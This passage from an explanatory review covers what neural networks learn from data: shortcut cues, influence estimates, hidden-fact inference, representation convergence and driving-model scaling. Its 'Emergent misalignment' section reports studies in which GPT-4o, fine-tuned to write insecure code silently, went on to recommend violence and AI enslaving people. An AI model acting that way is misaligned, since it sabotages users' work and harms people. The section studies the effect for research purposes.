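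Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, distinguished the two kinds at first, but the difference largely disappeared once the regression included prevalence. GPT-3.5's result was borderline (p = 0.04). GPT-4 clearly distinguished them (p < 0.00001), and its ratings of individual items also correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.61) than those of GPT-3.5 (0.49) or the older models (at most 0.28).

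The older models' failure is hard to interpret because they were tested differently. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same question as the human participants, but judged the older models by how similar their internal vectors were for a thing and its property. Similarity may be a poor measure of what a model has learned about "because". The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoids this problem, although OpenAI has not published the differences in their size and training data.

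GPT-4's success is good evidence against the claim that a system trained by association can't represent the distinction. Hu and colleagues go further and conclude that language models can learn sophisticated causal models from language alone, but their ratings do not test this directly. Text may state the distinction openly in definitions and explanations, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer questions. A model could learn which properties people treat as essential without representing why tigers have stripes.

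### Scale, variety and the old failures

Extra layers barely helped in Jo and Bengio's test. New training data that broke the correlation between the cue and the right answer helped in that test, and also with ResNet-50 and BERT. Varied data helps most when it varies the cue in question. For example, training on repainted pictures did not protect against blurring.

Large web collections contain many such variations without anyone planning them. This probably explains part of CLIP's success with sketches, and the best recent image models have matched people even on distortions designed to be new to the models. The results of the generics study are also consistent with a benefit from scale, though size, data and later training all changed together. Scale alone did not guarantee better results in the mathematics tests, where adding the irrelevant clause reduced accuracy more in some newer models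 than in older ones.

### Do people also rely on shortcuts?

A model's failure on an altered-input test would mean less if people failed it too. When an image's shape and texture conflict, neither answer is correct, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants so. The 95.9% therefore measures people's preference for shape, not their accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that a model's response to an adversarial example counts as an error only because people decide which changes shouldn't matter. Jo and Bengio concede that comparing a network with a person is unfair, because people have seen objects in far more kinds of light, from more angles and behind more obstacles.

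People also make mistakes on sentences like those in HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%, while paid online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But the workers did about equally well when the right answer was "implies" (75%) and when it was not (77%). The models were nearly perfect when the answer was "implies" and nearly always wrong when it was not. The word-overlap rule predicts that imbalance, so it can explain the models' errors but not most of the workers'.

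## Large language models: what their training text does and does not explain

Altering a language model's inputs can show which cues it relies on, but not where in its training text it learned them. To find out, researchers have traced answers back to particular documents, fine-tuned models on text that leaves a fact unstated, and compared the internal representations of separately trained models.

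### Estimating the influence of a document

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for billions of documents would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

The estimate starts from gradients. An example's gradient states, for every parameter, how fast the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased. Training on a document moves the parameters against the document's gradient. If the gradient for an answer points in a similar direction, the same step also makes that answer more probable. The method then corrects for curvature, because in some directions even a small change would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and a single document cannot move the parameters far in those directions. The influence of document z on answer q is

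I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where g_q and g_z are the two gradients and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures of the average training loss. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on q if z were missing.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_z = (1, 1) and g_q = (2, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The influence is 2 × 1/10 + 1 × 1/1 = 1.2. With 1,000 training examples, removing z should raise the loss on q by about 0.0012. The first parameter has the larger gradient for q but contributes less, because changing it would raise the loss on the other examples more.

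For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

### Procedures and facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer, and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

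| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's lower figure is probably explained by its more obscure factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them did not rank in the top 500.

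The highly ranked documents often demonstrated a method. The top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues still think that the shared layout of the answers accounts for some of the overlap among the slope questions.

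These results are evidence against the idea that the models look up stored answers to sums. But the influential documents often state the procedure. Unlike the networks trained on modular addition, a model that learns the slope formula from a textbook page has not inferred hidden structure from examples alone. The rankings also cannot show how a model carries out a procedure it has learned. For addition, it may use many overlapping heuristics.

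Another limitation is that the sample covers only part of the training data, so it could leave out the documents that mattered most for the mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple sums. They also calculated influence on the whole response, including the written steps, so a document could rank highly because it helps with the wording of a solution rather than its result.

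### How reliable are influence estimates?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates by retraining. They chose four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each, they trained one small model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference. They then counted how many of the removed sentences three influence methods ranked in the top ten.

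The best results for grammar ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35%. In a closer look at one method, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both things it connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. The other sentences were often related to the target. For "the boy hurt himself", for example, "the boy hurt his knee" could provide partial support. But some rankings were high because the method gives too much weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

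The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text reasonably supported. When retrained without the supporting sentences, it failed on 261 of these but still got the other 60% or so right. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, and the test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes do well by preferring common answers. Even so, a model evidently doesn't always need a sentence that states a fact to answer a question about it. When Ruis and colleagues failed to find a factual answer among the influential documents, their method may have missed the right document, or there may have been no single right document.

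Other evaluations also give reasons for caution about influence estimates. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) finds that the estimates performed poorly on several tasks and suggests that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculations. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a standard keyword search finds the supporting documents better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually changing the data.

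Individual rankings are therefore weak evidence. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions is more credible, because they used the same method for both and the differences were large. When they removed influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model, its accuracy also fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

### What word counts can predict

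Text matching, which means searching the training data for the words of a new text, is simpler than estimating influence. The classic version is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same n − 1 tokens in that data.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on n. At each point in a new document, their program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in a collection of 360 billion tokens, and counts what came next there. It gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a program that used only the last four tokens. The researchers had already removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. Nearly half the tokens in ordinary writing can therefore be predicted by looking up word sequences, without any representation of the subject.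 The program completed names and stock phrases well but recalled facts poorly, such as which name should come next.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how closely a transformer's predictions follow n-gram counts from its training text. Each of Nguyen's rules predicts the next token from the last seven, any of which it can keep, drop or replace with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories and compared its predictions on new stories with those of 378 such rules. For 78% of tokens, the closest rule had the same top prediction as the model. With a slightly different way of choosing the closest rule, the figure was 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

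These figures overstate what counting can explain, because the analysis picks the closest rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. A fixed procedure that always used the longest match, up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description rather than an explanation. Knowing which words matter in a sentence may require understanding the story, which counts alone don't provide. A model that represented the characters and events would also agree with simple counts most of the time, since most next words are easy to guess.

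### Tracing whole tasks

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of task. They paired related phrases from the questions and answers and counted the training documents that contained both. They then compared these counts with the models' performance and tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers whose phrase pairs appeared in more documents.

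The link was strongest for trivia questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35 (1 would mean exactly the same order). It was weaker for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and not significant for translation or GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a very different method.

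The mathematics result adds little, however, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so they had almost no mathematical ability to trace to the training text. Wang and colleagues also treat any departure from the phrase counts as generalisation, including mistakes. The translation result is more informative, since the larger models could translate and did better in languages with more matching phrase pairs. Their probabilities for particular phrases still didn't follow the counts, so they seem to have learned something more general from the extra text than a list of phrase pairs.

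These studies searched samples or counted phrases. The makers of OLMo, a language model, have published all its training data, so anyone can search the complete set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and returns exact matches in under five seconds on average. The tool is this fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows, so it can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

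In one example, OLMo solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool found a word-for-word match in the training data for one line of the solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. This is a routine calculation, and the match does not prove that the model copied it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret matching documents as causes of a response, or even as support for its claims.

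A lack of matches is equally inconclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming a program's variables broke up the longer matches, although the code still did the same thing. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions in several languages. It found little overlap with the training text, and most of it was in the reasoning around a judgment rather than the judgment itself. The model could still have learned its judgments from documents that express them in other words.

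### Facts that no document states

With fine-tuning, researchers can control exactly which evidence a model receives. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, used this to test whether a model can infer a fact from many examples that never state it. Their best-known experiment hid the identity of a city:

1. Give Paris a meaningless name, such as "City 50337". Do the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.
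2. Write thousands of short examples, each giving the distance or direction between one hidden city and a known one. City 50337 might be 16,900 km from Sydney, for instance.
3. Use only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city can't give the answer away, and add some noise to the distances.
4. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on all 25,225 examples.
5. Ask which city City 50337 is, with none of the examples in the prompt and no opportunity to write out any reasoning.

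The distance from Sydney puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second place gives another circle, which crosses the first at most at two points, and a third distance is usually enough to choose between them. No single example identifies the city as Paris, so the model has to combine several.

Averaged over ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. In a multiple-choice question about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. Treutlein and colleagues compared these results with the model's answers to the same questions about other cities, to rule out a general tendency to say "Paris", and it consistently beat this baseline.

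The model probably inferred the city during fine-tuning rather than when it answered the question. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, although GPT-4 did better in early trials.

The other four tasks had different hidden facts. In one, the model received pairs of numbers produced by unnamed functions, such as x + 14, and could often write the function in Python afterwards. It could also write x + 883, which is unlikely to occur often in training text, but had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In another task, models received single coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models rarely stated the right probability, but those trained on the 80% coin usually gave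 the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference alone was enough to classify 22 of 24 models correctly.

This is good evidence that training on surface regularities can recover a hidden variable. The distances are ordinary numbers in text, and none of them identifies the city. But GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, and probably its distances from many other cities, before it saw these examples. Training could lower the loss on all the new examples at once simply by making the internal representation of "City 50337" more like that of Paris. The taxi models in the Manhattan experiments had to build a map from nothing, which is much harder.

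The model also used City 50337's identity inconsistently. It could use it to answer questions about countries and food, but not reliably to predict distances, the task from which it had learned the identity. Its average error was 283 km for new cities more than 2,000 km away, but it did much worse on nearby cities. Someone who knew that City 50337 was Paris would also know that Brussels is close. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its fine-tuning data.

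They do not claim that models routinely do this with ordinary training text. Their datasets repeated the same kind of evidence thousands of times, whereas clues on the web are scattered among irrelevant documents. When the task gave the hidden functions no name, models performed poorly, though still better than the baseline.

### Emergent misalignment

The unstated fact can also be about the model itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe behaviour they have learned from examples, even when no example describes it. In a related experiment, the training examples changed how a model behaved on unrelated subjects.

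In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence, for example, or proposed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

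Control experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | about 20% |
| Secure code | almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a class on computer security | almost none |

The first and third rows used the same code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. In the first row, an assistant that writes this code is sabotaging the user's work, while in the third it is doing what the user asked. The model's later behaviour depended on what the examples implied about the assistant but never stated. The variety of examples also mattered, since a model trained repeatedly on 500 of them was much less misaligned than one trained for the same number of steps on all 6,000.

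The fine-tuning data fit an assistant that is malicious only when writing code as well as one that is malicious in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why training favours the general version. They used bad medical advice instead of code, and to produce a model that was harmful only on medical questions, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general version reached a lower loss with smaller changes to the parameters. This resembles the simplicity bias described above, except that the model's earlier training largely determines which rule is simple.

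In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI proposed an explanation of where the general rule comes from. They found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in misaligned models and was also strong when a model processed lines spoken by morally questionable characters. Increasing this activity made a normal model misaligned, and reducing it had the opposite effect. On this account, the model had learned from stories and other writing that people who do one kind of harm often do others, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it more likely to imitate such a person.

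The change is broad but uneven, since most answers remained normal even on the selected questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong case in which the model was better aligned in general and fitted the harmful examples equally well. This fits the explanation by Turner and colleagues, though a failed search does not prove that no such solution exists.

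Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity. The shifts on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the unrelated questions. Narrow training therefore shifted this activity in a fairly general direction, as both 2025 explanations would predict.

Emergent misalignment is an unwanted form of out-of-distribution generalisation. A model that learned only the surface regularity, that replies to coding requests contain certain flaws, would have been less harmful. The result shows that a model can infer more than its examples establish, because its pretraining makes some explanations of those examples much more likely than others.

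### Do separate models learn the same thing?

If models recover the structure behind their data, models trained on different kinds of data about the same world should resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as image models and language models get larger, the models increasingly represent the same things as similar. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

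Huh and colleagues compare models by which items each one places close together, because models store information in different coordinates and comparing their activations directly would be meaningless. They take about 1,000 pictures with captions, give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, and list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. For example, if the two models' lists for a captioned picture of a beagle share four neighbours, that item scores 0.4. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

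Researchers also use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items rather than just the nearest ones, and gives 1 for identical patterns. Another measure, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network still works after training only a simple connecting layer, the later layers can use what the early layers computed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable.

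Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provided a stronger kind of evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Text embedding models turn a passage into a vector, and each model uses its own coordinates. The researchers learned to translate one model's vectors into another's without having both models' vectors for any passage. They trained a translator to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, and required that translating a vector there and back return something close to the original. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones.

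Translating between the two sets of vectors would be impossible if their shapes were unrelated. If one model represents passages about cooking as a dense cluster close to gardening and far from law, a translator can find the matching cluster in the other model from these relations alone. But all the models in this test represented text, much of it probably from similar sources. The result shows that separate models find the same regularities in language, and is weaker evidence that they have found what produced the language.

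Shared training data also complicates the comparison between pictures and captions. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and the web contains both the photographs and the text, so agreement could come from the habits of photographers and writers rather than from the objects. Models can also agree on surface regularities. The four ImageNet networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested all relied more on texture than on shape, but their agreement was not evidence that texture is the better cue for recognising a cat.

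*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a further objection, based on language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It measured the similarity of the models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The average was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture and concludes that training makes them less alike. It also found the strongest agreement on difficult problems that the models failed to solve.

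The random models show that a high CKA need not come from learning, but they don't show how much of the trained models' similarity comes from the architecture. An untrained network mostly passes on relations already in its input, so two such networks will have a high CKA. Training could replace these relations with different ones that the models also share, and CKA could still fall.

The choice of measure also affects the result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports that different similarity measures give inconsistent results and that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which are more likely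 in larger models. If so, part of the rise in similarity with model size would not come from the models capturing the structure of reality.

Picture and text models also agree only weakly on details. The highest neighbour scores Huh and colleagues found were around 0.16, meaning the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. The researchers leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. With only 1,000 varied items, models can share some neighbours just by putting dogs with dogs and buildings with buildings. A million pictures would include thousands of dogs, so sharing neighbours would require agreement about much finer details.

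### Why scores on new tasks measure more than text

Current models no longer learn only by predicting text, so their success on a task that their training text can't have contained doesn't reliably show how much structure they extracted from that text.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, started by the researcher François Chollet, consist of tasks designed to be unfamiliar. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Newer models have since passed these scores.

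Training text cannot explain the difference between o3's two scores, because the model was the same both times. With more computation, a model can write out more possible rules, check them against the examples and compare several attempts.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the benchmark. In this training, a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. The rewards provide information that was never in the text, much as AlphaZero learned to play chess from the results of games against itself. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, so the format was familiar even though the test puzzles were new.

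Tools add more information from outside the model. A model that can run code can get an exact result without having learned arithmetic, and one that can search the web can find text that was not in its training data. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, are interactive games without instructions. A player discovers the rules by acting and watching what changes, and so gets much of the relevant evidence during the test.

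Text prediction still matters for these scores. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned from text, and it would rarely find a correct solution to reward if that model never produced one. To estimate how much the text contributes, researchers would have to test the model before reinforcement learning, without tools and with a fixed limit on answer length. Treutlein and colleagues came closer to this by allowing no written reasoning and no examples in the prompt, but they tested chat models that had already gone through further training.

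## Driving logs: what models learn by predicting recorded traffic

A driving model can learn from recordings alone, without the reinforcement learning and tools that complicate the evidence from language models. In 2018, researchers at Waymo concluded that imitating recordings was not enough to make a good driver. In 2025, another Waymo team found that models trained to predict traffic drove better in simulation when trained with more computation. In studies outside Waymo, driving stopped improving much sooner. Tests with altered inputs have also shown that driving models use several shortcuts.

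### Why imitation alone fell short

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving. A separate system converted the sensor data into a simple top-down map showing the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each road user. The network had to predict from this map the path the human driver took next.

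The network still got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets, or hit them. The researchers attribute this to compounding error. Skilled drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of returning to it. If the car drifts a little to one side, the network's input no longer looks quite like the training data, so its next decision is likely to be worse and the car drifts further.

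A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets a fraction ε of its decisions wrong on familiar inputs, and a drive consists of T decisions. If the model recovers from each mistake immediately, it makes about εT bad decisions. If a mistake instead leads to inputs so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too, the mistake spoils half the drive on average, and the total can reach about εT²/2. For a 30-second drive with ten decisions a second and one mistake in a thousand, that is up to 45 bad decisions instead of 0.3. The taxi-route model that usually failed after a single detour was close to this worst case.

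Open-loop evaluation does not reveal compounding error. The model predicts the next few seconds of a recording, and researchers measure how far its prediction is from what the driver did. Each new prediction starts from the driver's recorded position, so no mistake carries over. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect its next input.

Bansal and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the training data to teach the network to recover from them. They took a recorded path, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the new position and back to the original path. Some of these new paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, which the human drivers' paths never did, so the researchers could also train the network with penalties for both.

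In one test, the car started off-centre before a bend, in 20 variations. The network that only imitated never recovered, while the final version always did. With a parked car ahead, the imitating network crashed in about half the runs and the final version in 10%. Yet the imitating network had the lower open-loop error on 10,000 recorded test examples, so choosing between the two by that measure would have favoured the worse driver. The final version also drove a real car, although it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

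### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues returned to plain prediction with about 300 times as much driving, 447,000 hours over 5.6 million miles. They cut the recordings into 30-second pieces and started a new training example every 1.5 seconds, which gave 541 million examples.

The researchers wanted to know how best to use a given amount of computation. A larger model needs more computation for each example, so with the same total it trains on fewer examples. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of total computation. For each level, they plotted the final loss against model size, fitted a U-shaped curve and took the size at its lowest point as the best.

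They describe the loss with the same formula that others had used for language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because traffic is partly unpredictable.

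If computation C is proportional to N × D, minimising this formula for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Baniodeh and colleagues used the U-shaped curves to estimate these two exponents as 0.63 ± 0.08 for model size and 0.44 ± 0.06 for data. With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide the computation between model size and data, whereas α and β set how fast the loss falls.

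For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest two reasons. Most recordings show common manoeuvres such as driving straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the uncommon ones. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language. They tested neither idea. They also point out that the best model size differs by a factor of 10 to 100 between other kinds of data, such as text and images.

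The best loss for each budget fell roughly as a power law, but the curve bent, and a power law that levels off at a constant fitted much better. Baniodeh and colleagues think limits in the dataset and the input are more likely causes of this levelling off than the true unpredictability of traffic. If unpredictability were the cause, the models would already have learned most of what the recordings can teach. Neighbouring examples in the dataset overlap by 14.5 of their 16 seconds, so the 541 million examples contain far less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping examples would. The input also leaves out much of what a driver can see. For instance, a pedestrian who looks round before stepping into the road may appear only as a moving box.

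### From better forecasts to better driving

To test the models as drivers, the researchers briefly trained them further to plan only for the test car, along a given route. During each 30-second simulated drive, the model generated 128 possible plans ten times a second. A fixed rule chose one that was close to the others and made good progress, and the car followed it until the next update. Some of the surrounding road users repeated their recorded movements, while learned models controlled others and could react to the car.

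The number of failed drives fell as the computation used for the original training increased, following a curve similar to the loss curve. The researchers had adjusted the rule for each model so that all were about equally assertive, so the larger models did not do better simply by driving more timidly.

A drive counted as a failure if the car collided, got much further than the human driver had, or fell far behind. This definition partly measures how closely the car imitated the human. A car could fail for safely passing a slow lorry that the human had stayed behind, and an unsafe drive could pass if the car kept pace with the human and happened not to collide. The published curve also combines the three kinds of failure, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

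Baniodeh and colleagues do not claim a law for either the forecasting distances or the failures, because their budgets span too narrow a range. A parabola fitted the forecasting distances even better than a power law, although nobody would expect it to hold at much larger scales. Waymo's blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, goes further and presents the simulations as a first sign that more data and computation can improve real-world driving. That may well be true, but the study tested none of these models on a road. Some of the simulated road users had also learned by imitation, so they may lack the same rare behaviour as the models being tested.

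As in ChauffeurNet, another system had already found the lanes, traffic lights and road users, so the models did not have to recognise them. This rules out shortcuts based on texture or lighting, but it also means the study provides little evidence about learning to drive from camera images.

### Learning from other road users

Recordings from a test car also show how the people around it drive. If a model could learn from them, a company would need fewer human demonstrations in its own cars. Baniodeh and colleagues tested this by training models to forecast eight road users at a time, excluding the test car. They then used the models to forecast the test car too.

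Models trained on recordings without the test car's own path predicted that path reasonably well with no further training. With more computation, their error fell at a similar rate to that of models trained on the test car's path. Recordings that included the path were still more useful, since ten miles without it helped only as much as two to three miles with it.

The result shows that what the models learned was not specific to one car or its drivers. It is weaker evidence that they learned why people drive as they do, since rules such as "follow the lane" and "slow down behind a slower car" apply to almost every vehicle on the same road. Using recordings from a single platform also made the test easier, because the other vehicles were always close to a Waymo car and often in the same queue or at the same junction. The researchers suggest repeating the test with recordings from other platforms,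 or with purely passive observations. A model that could still forecast the test car after training on those would have learned something much more general.

### When driving stops improving

Two studies of models that work directly from sensor data found a larger gap between forecasting and driving. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, with a single front camera as the main input, and tested them in places absent from the training data. The forecasts kept improving up to the largest dataset. But when the models drove on two simulated stretches of highway with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road rose only until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre.

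In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to four million examples from about 30,000 hours of driving, recorded with seven cameras and a laser scanner. The average distance between predicted and real paths fell as D^(−0.188), where D is the number of examples, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%. In simulation, the models' scores for efficiency and for following the route rose steadily, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Compliance with traffic rules improved overall, but unevenly.

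| Study | Input | Most data used | Forecasts | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Roads and road users already identified | 447,000 hours | Kept improving | Kept improving |
| Naumann and colleagues | Front camera | 8,192 hours | Kept improving, with shrinking gains | Level after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and laser scanner | about 30,000 hours | Kept improving | Safety gains slowed |

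Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their better result to using a simple model design and changing only its scale. Earlier comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop results often involved models with different architectures and training targets, which could hide a link between the two. But both sensor-based studies also used the same basic design throughout, so a consistent design cannot fully explain the better result.

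Differences between the simulators may explain more of the disagreement. Waymo's simulator produces the same kind of boxes and lines that its models were trained on, while a simulated camera image never looks quite like a real one. Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to reduce this difference and also tried larger planning networks, but neither change removed the plateau, which they attribute partly to compounding error. Zheng and colleagues caution that their simulated scenes did not fully match their recorded tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The three studies therefore disagree less than they appear to in the table, and none of them shows that better forecasts always lead to better driving.

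### Shortcuts and how to test for them

Driving models can also lower their forecasting error with shortcuts. ChauffeurNet discusses a possible shortcut based on the car's own past movements, similar to the dashboard light described earlier. A driver about to stop at a sign has usually begun to slow down, so a network could learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down.

Bansal and colleagues made past movement a less reliable cue by removing it from half of the training examples. They then tested the final network on 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and on another 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in every case. The scenes were simple and few, but this is a better test than prediction error because only the suspected cause changed.

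The car's present speed is a similar cue. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, cite the study of nuScenes by Li, Yu and colleagues as evidence that a model can do well on standard benchmarks while ignoring everything except the car's own state. Researchers can test for this by withholding the rest of the input and measuring how much accuracy remains. Naumann and colleagues left out past positions to prevent such shortcuts, but still gave their models the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration. On a straight road, these are enough to estimate the car's position three seconds later, the furthest ahead the models had to predict.

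Camera-based models can learn to judge an object's distance from its position in the picture while ignoring its size. On a flat road, more distant objects touch the ground higher in the picture and look smaller. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon tested which of these cues mattered to MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from one image. They pasted cars onto empty stretches of road and changed position and size separately. Moving a car up or down changed the estimated distance roughly as it should, although the estimates became less consistent. Changing only the car's size did not change the estimate.

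Height in the picture is a good cue to distance only if the road is flat and the camera's position and angle stay the same. TU Delft's own account of the study, *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, reports that the network completely missed a large white fridge pasted onto the road, although the cue should work for unfamiliar objects too because it does not depend on the type of object. The fridge's lower edge did not contrast enough with the road, and adding a shadow there made such objects detectable. The network had apparently learned to find where an object meets the road by looking for a dark line, which real objects in its training pictures usually had.

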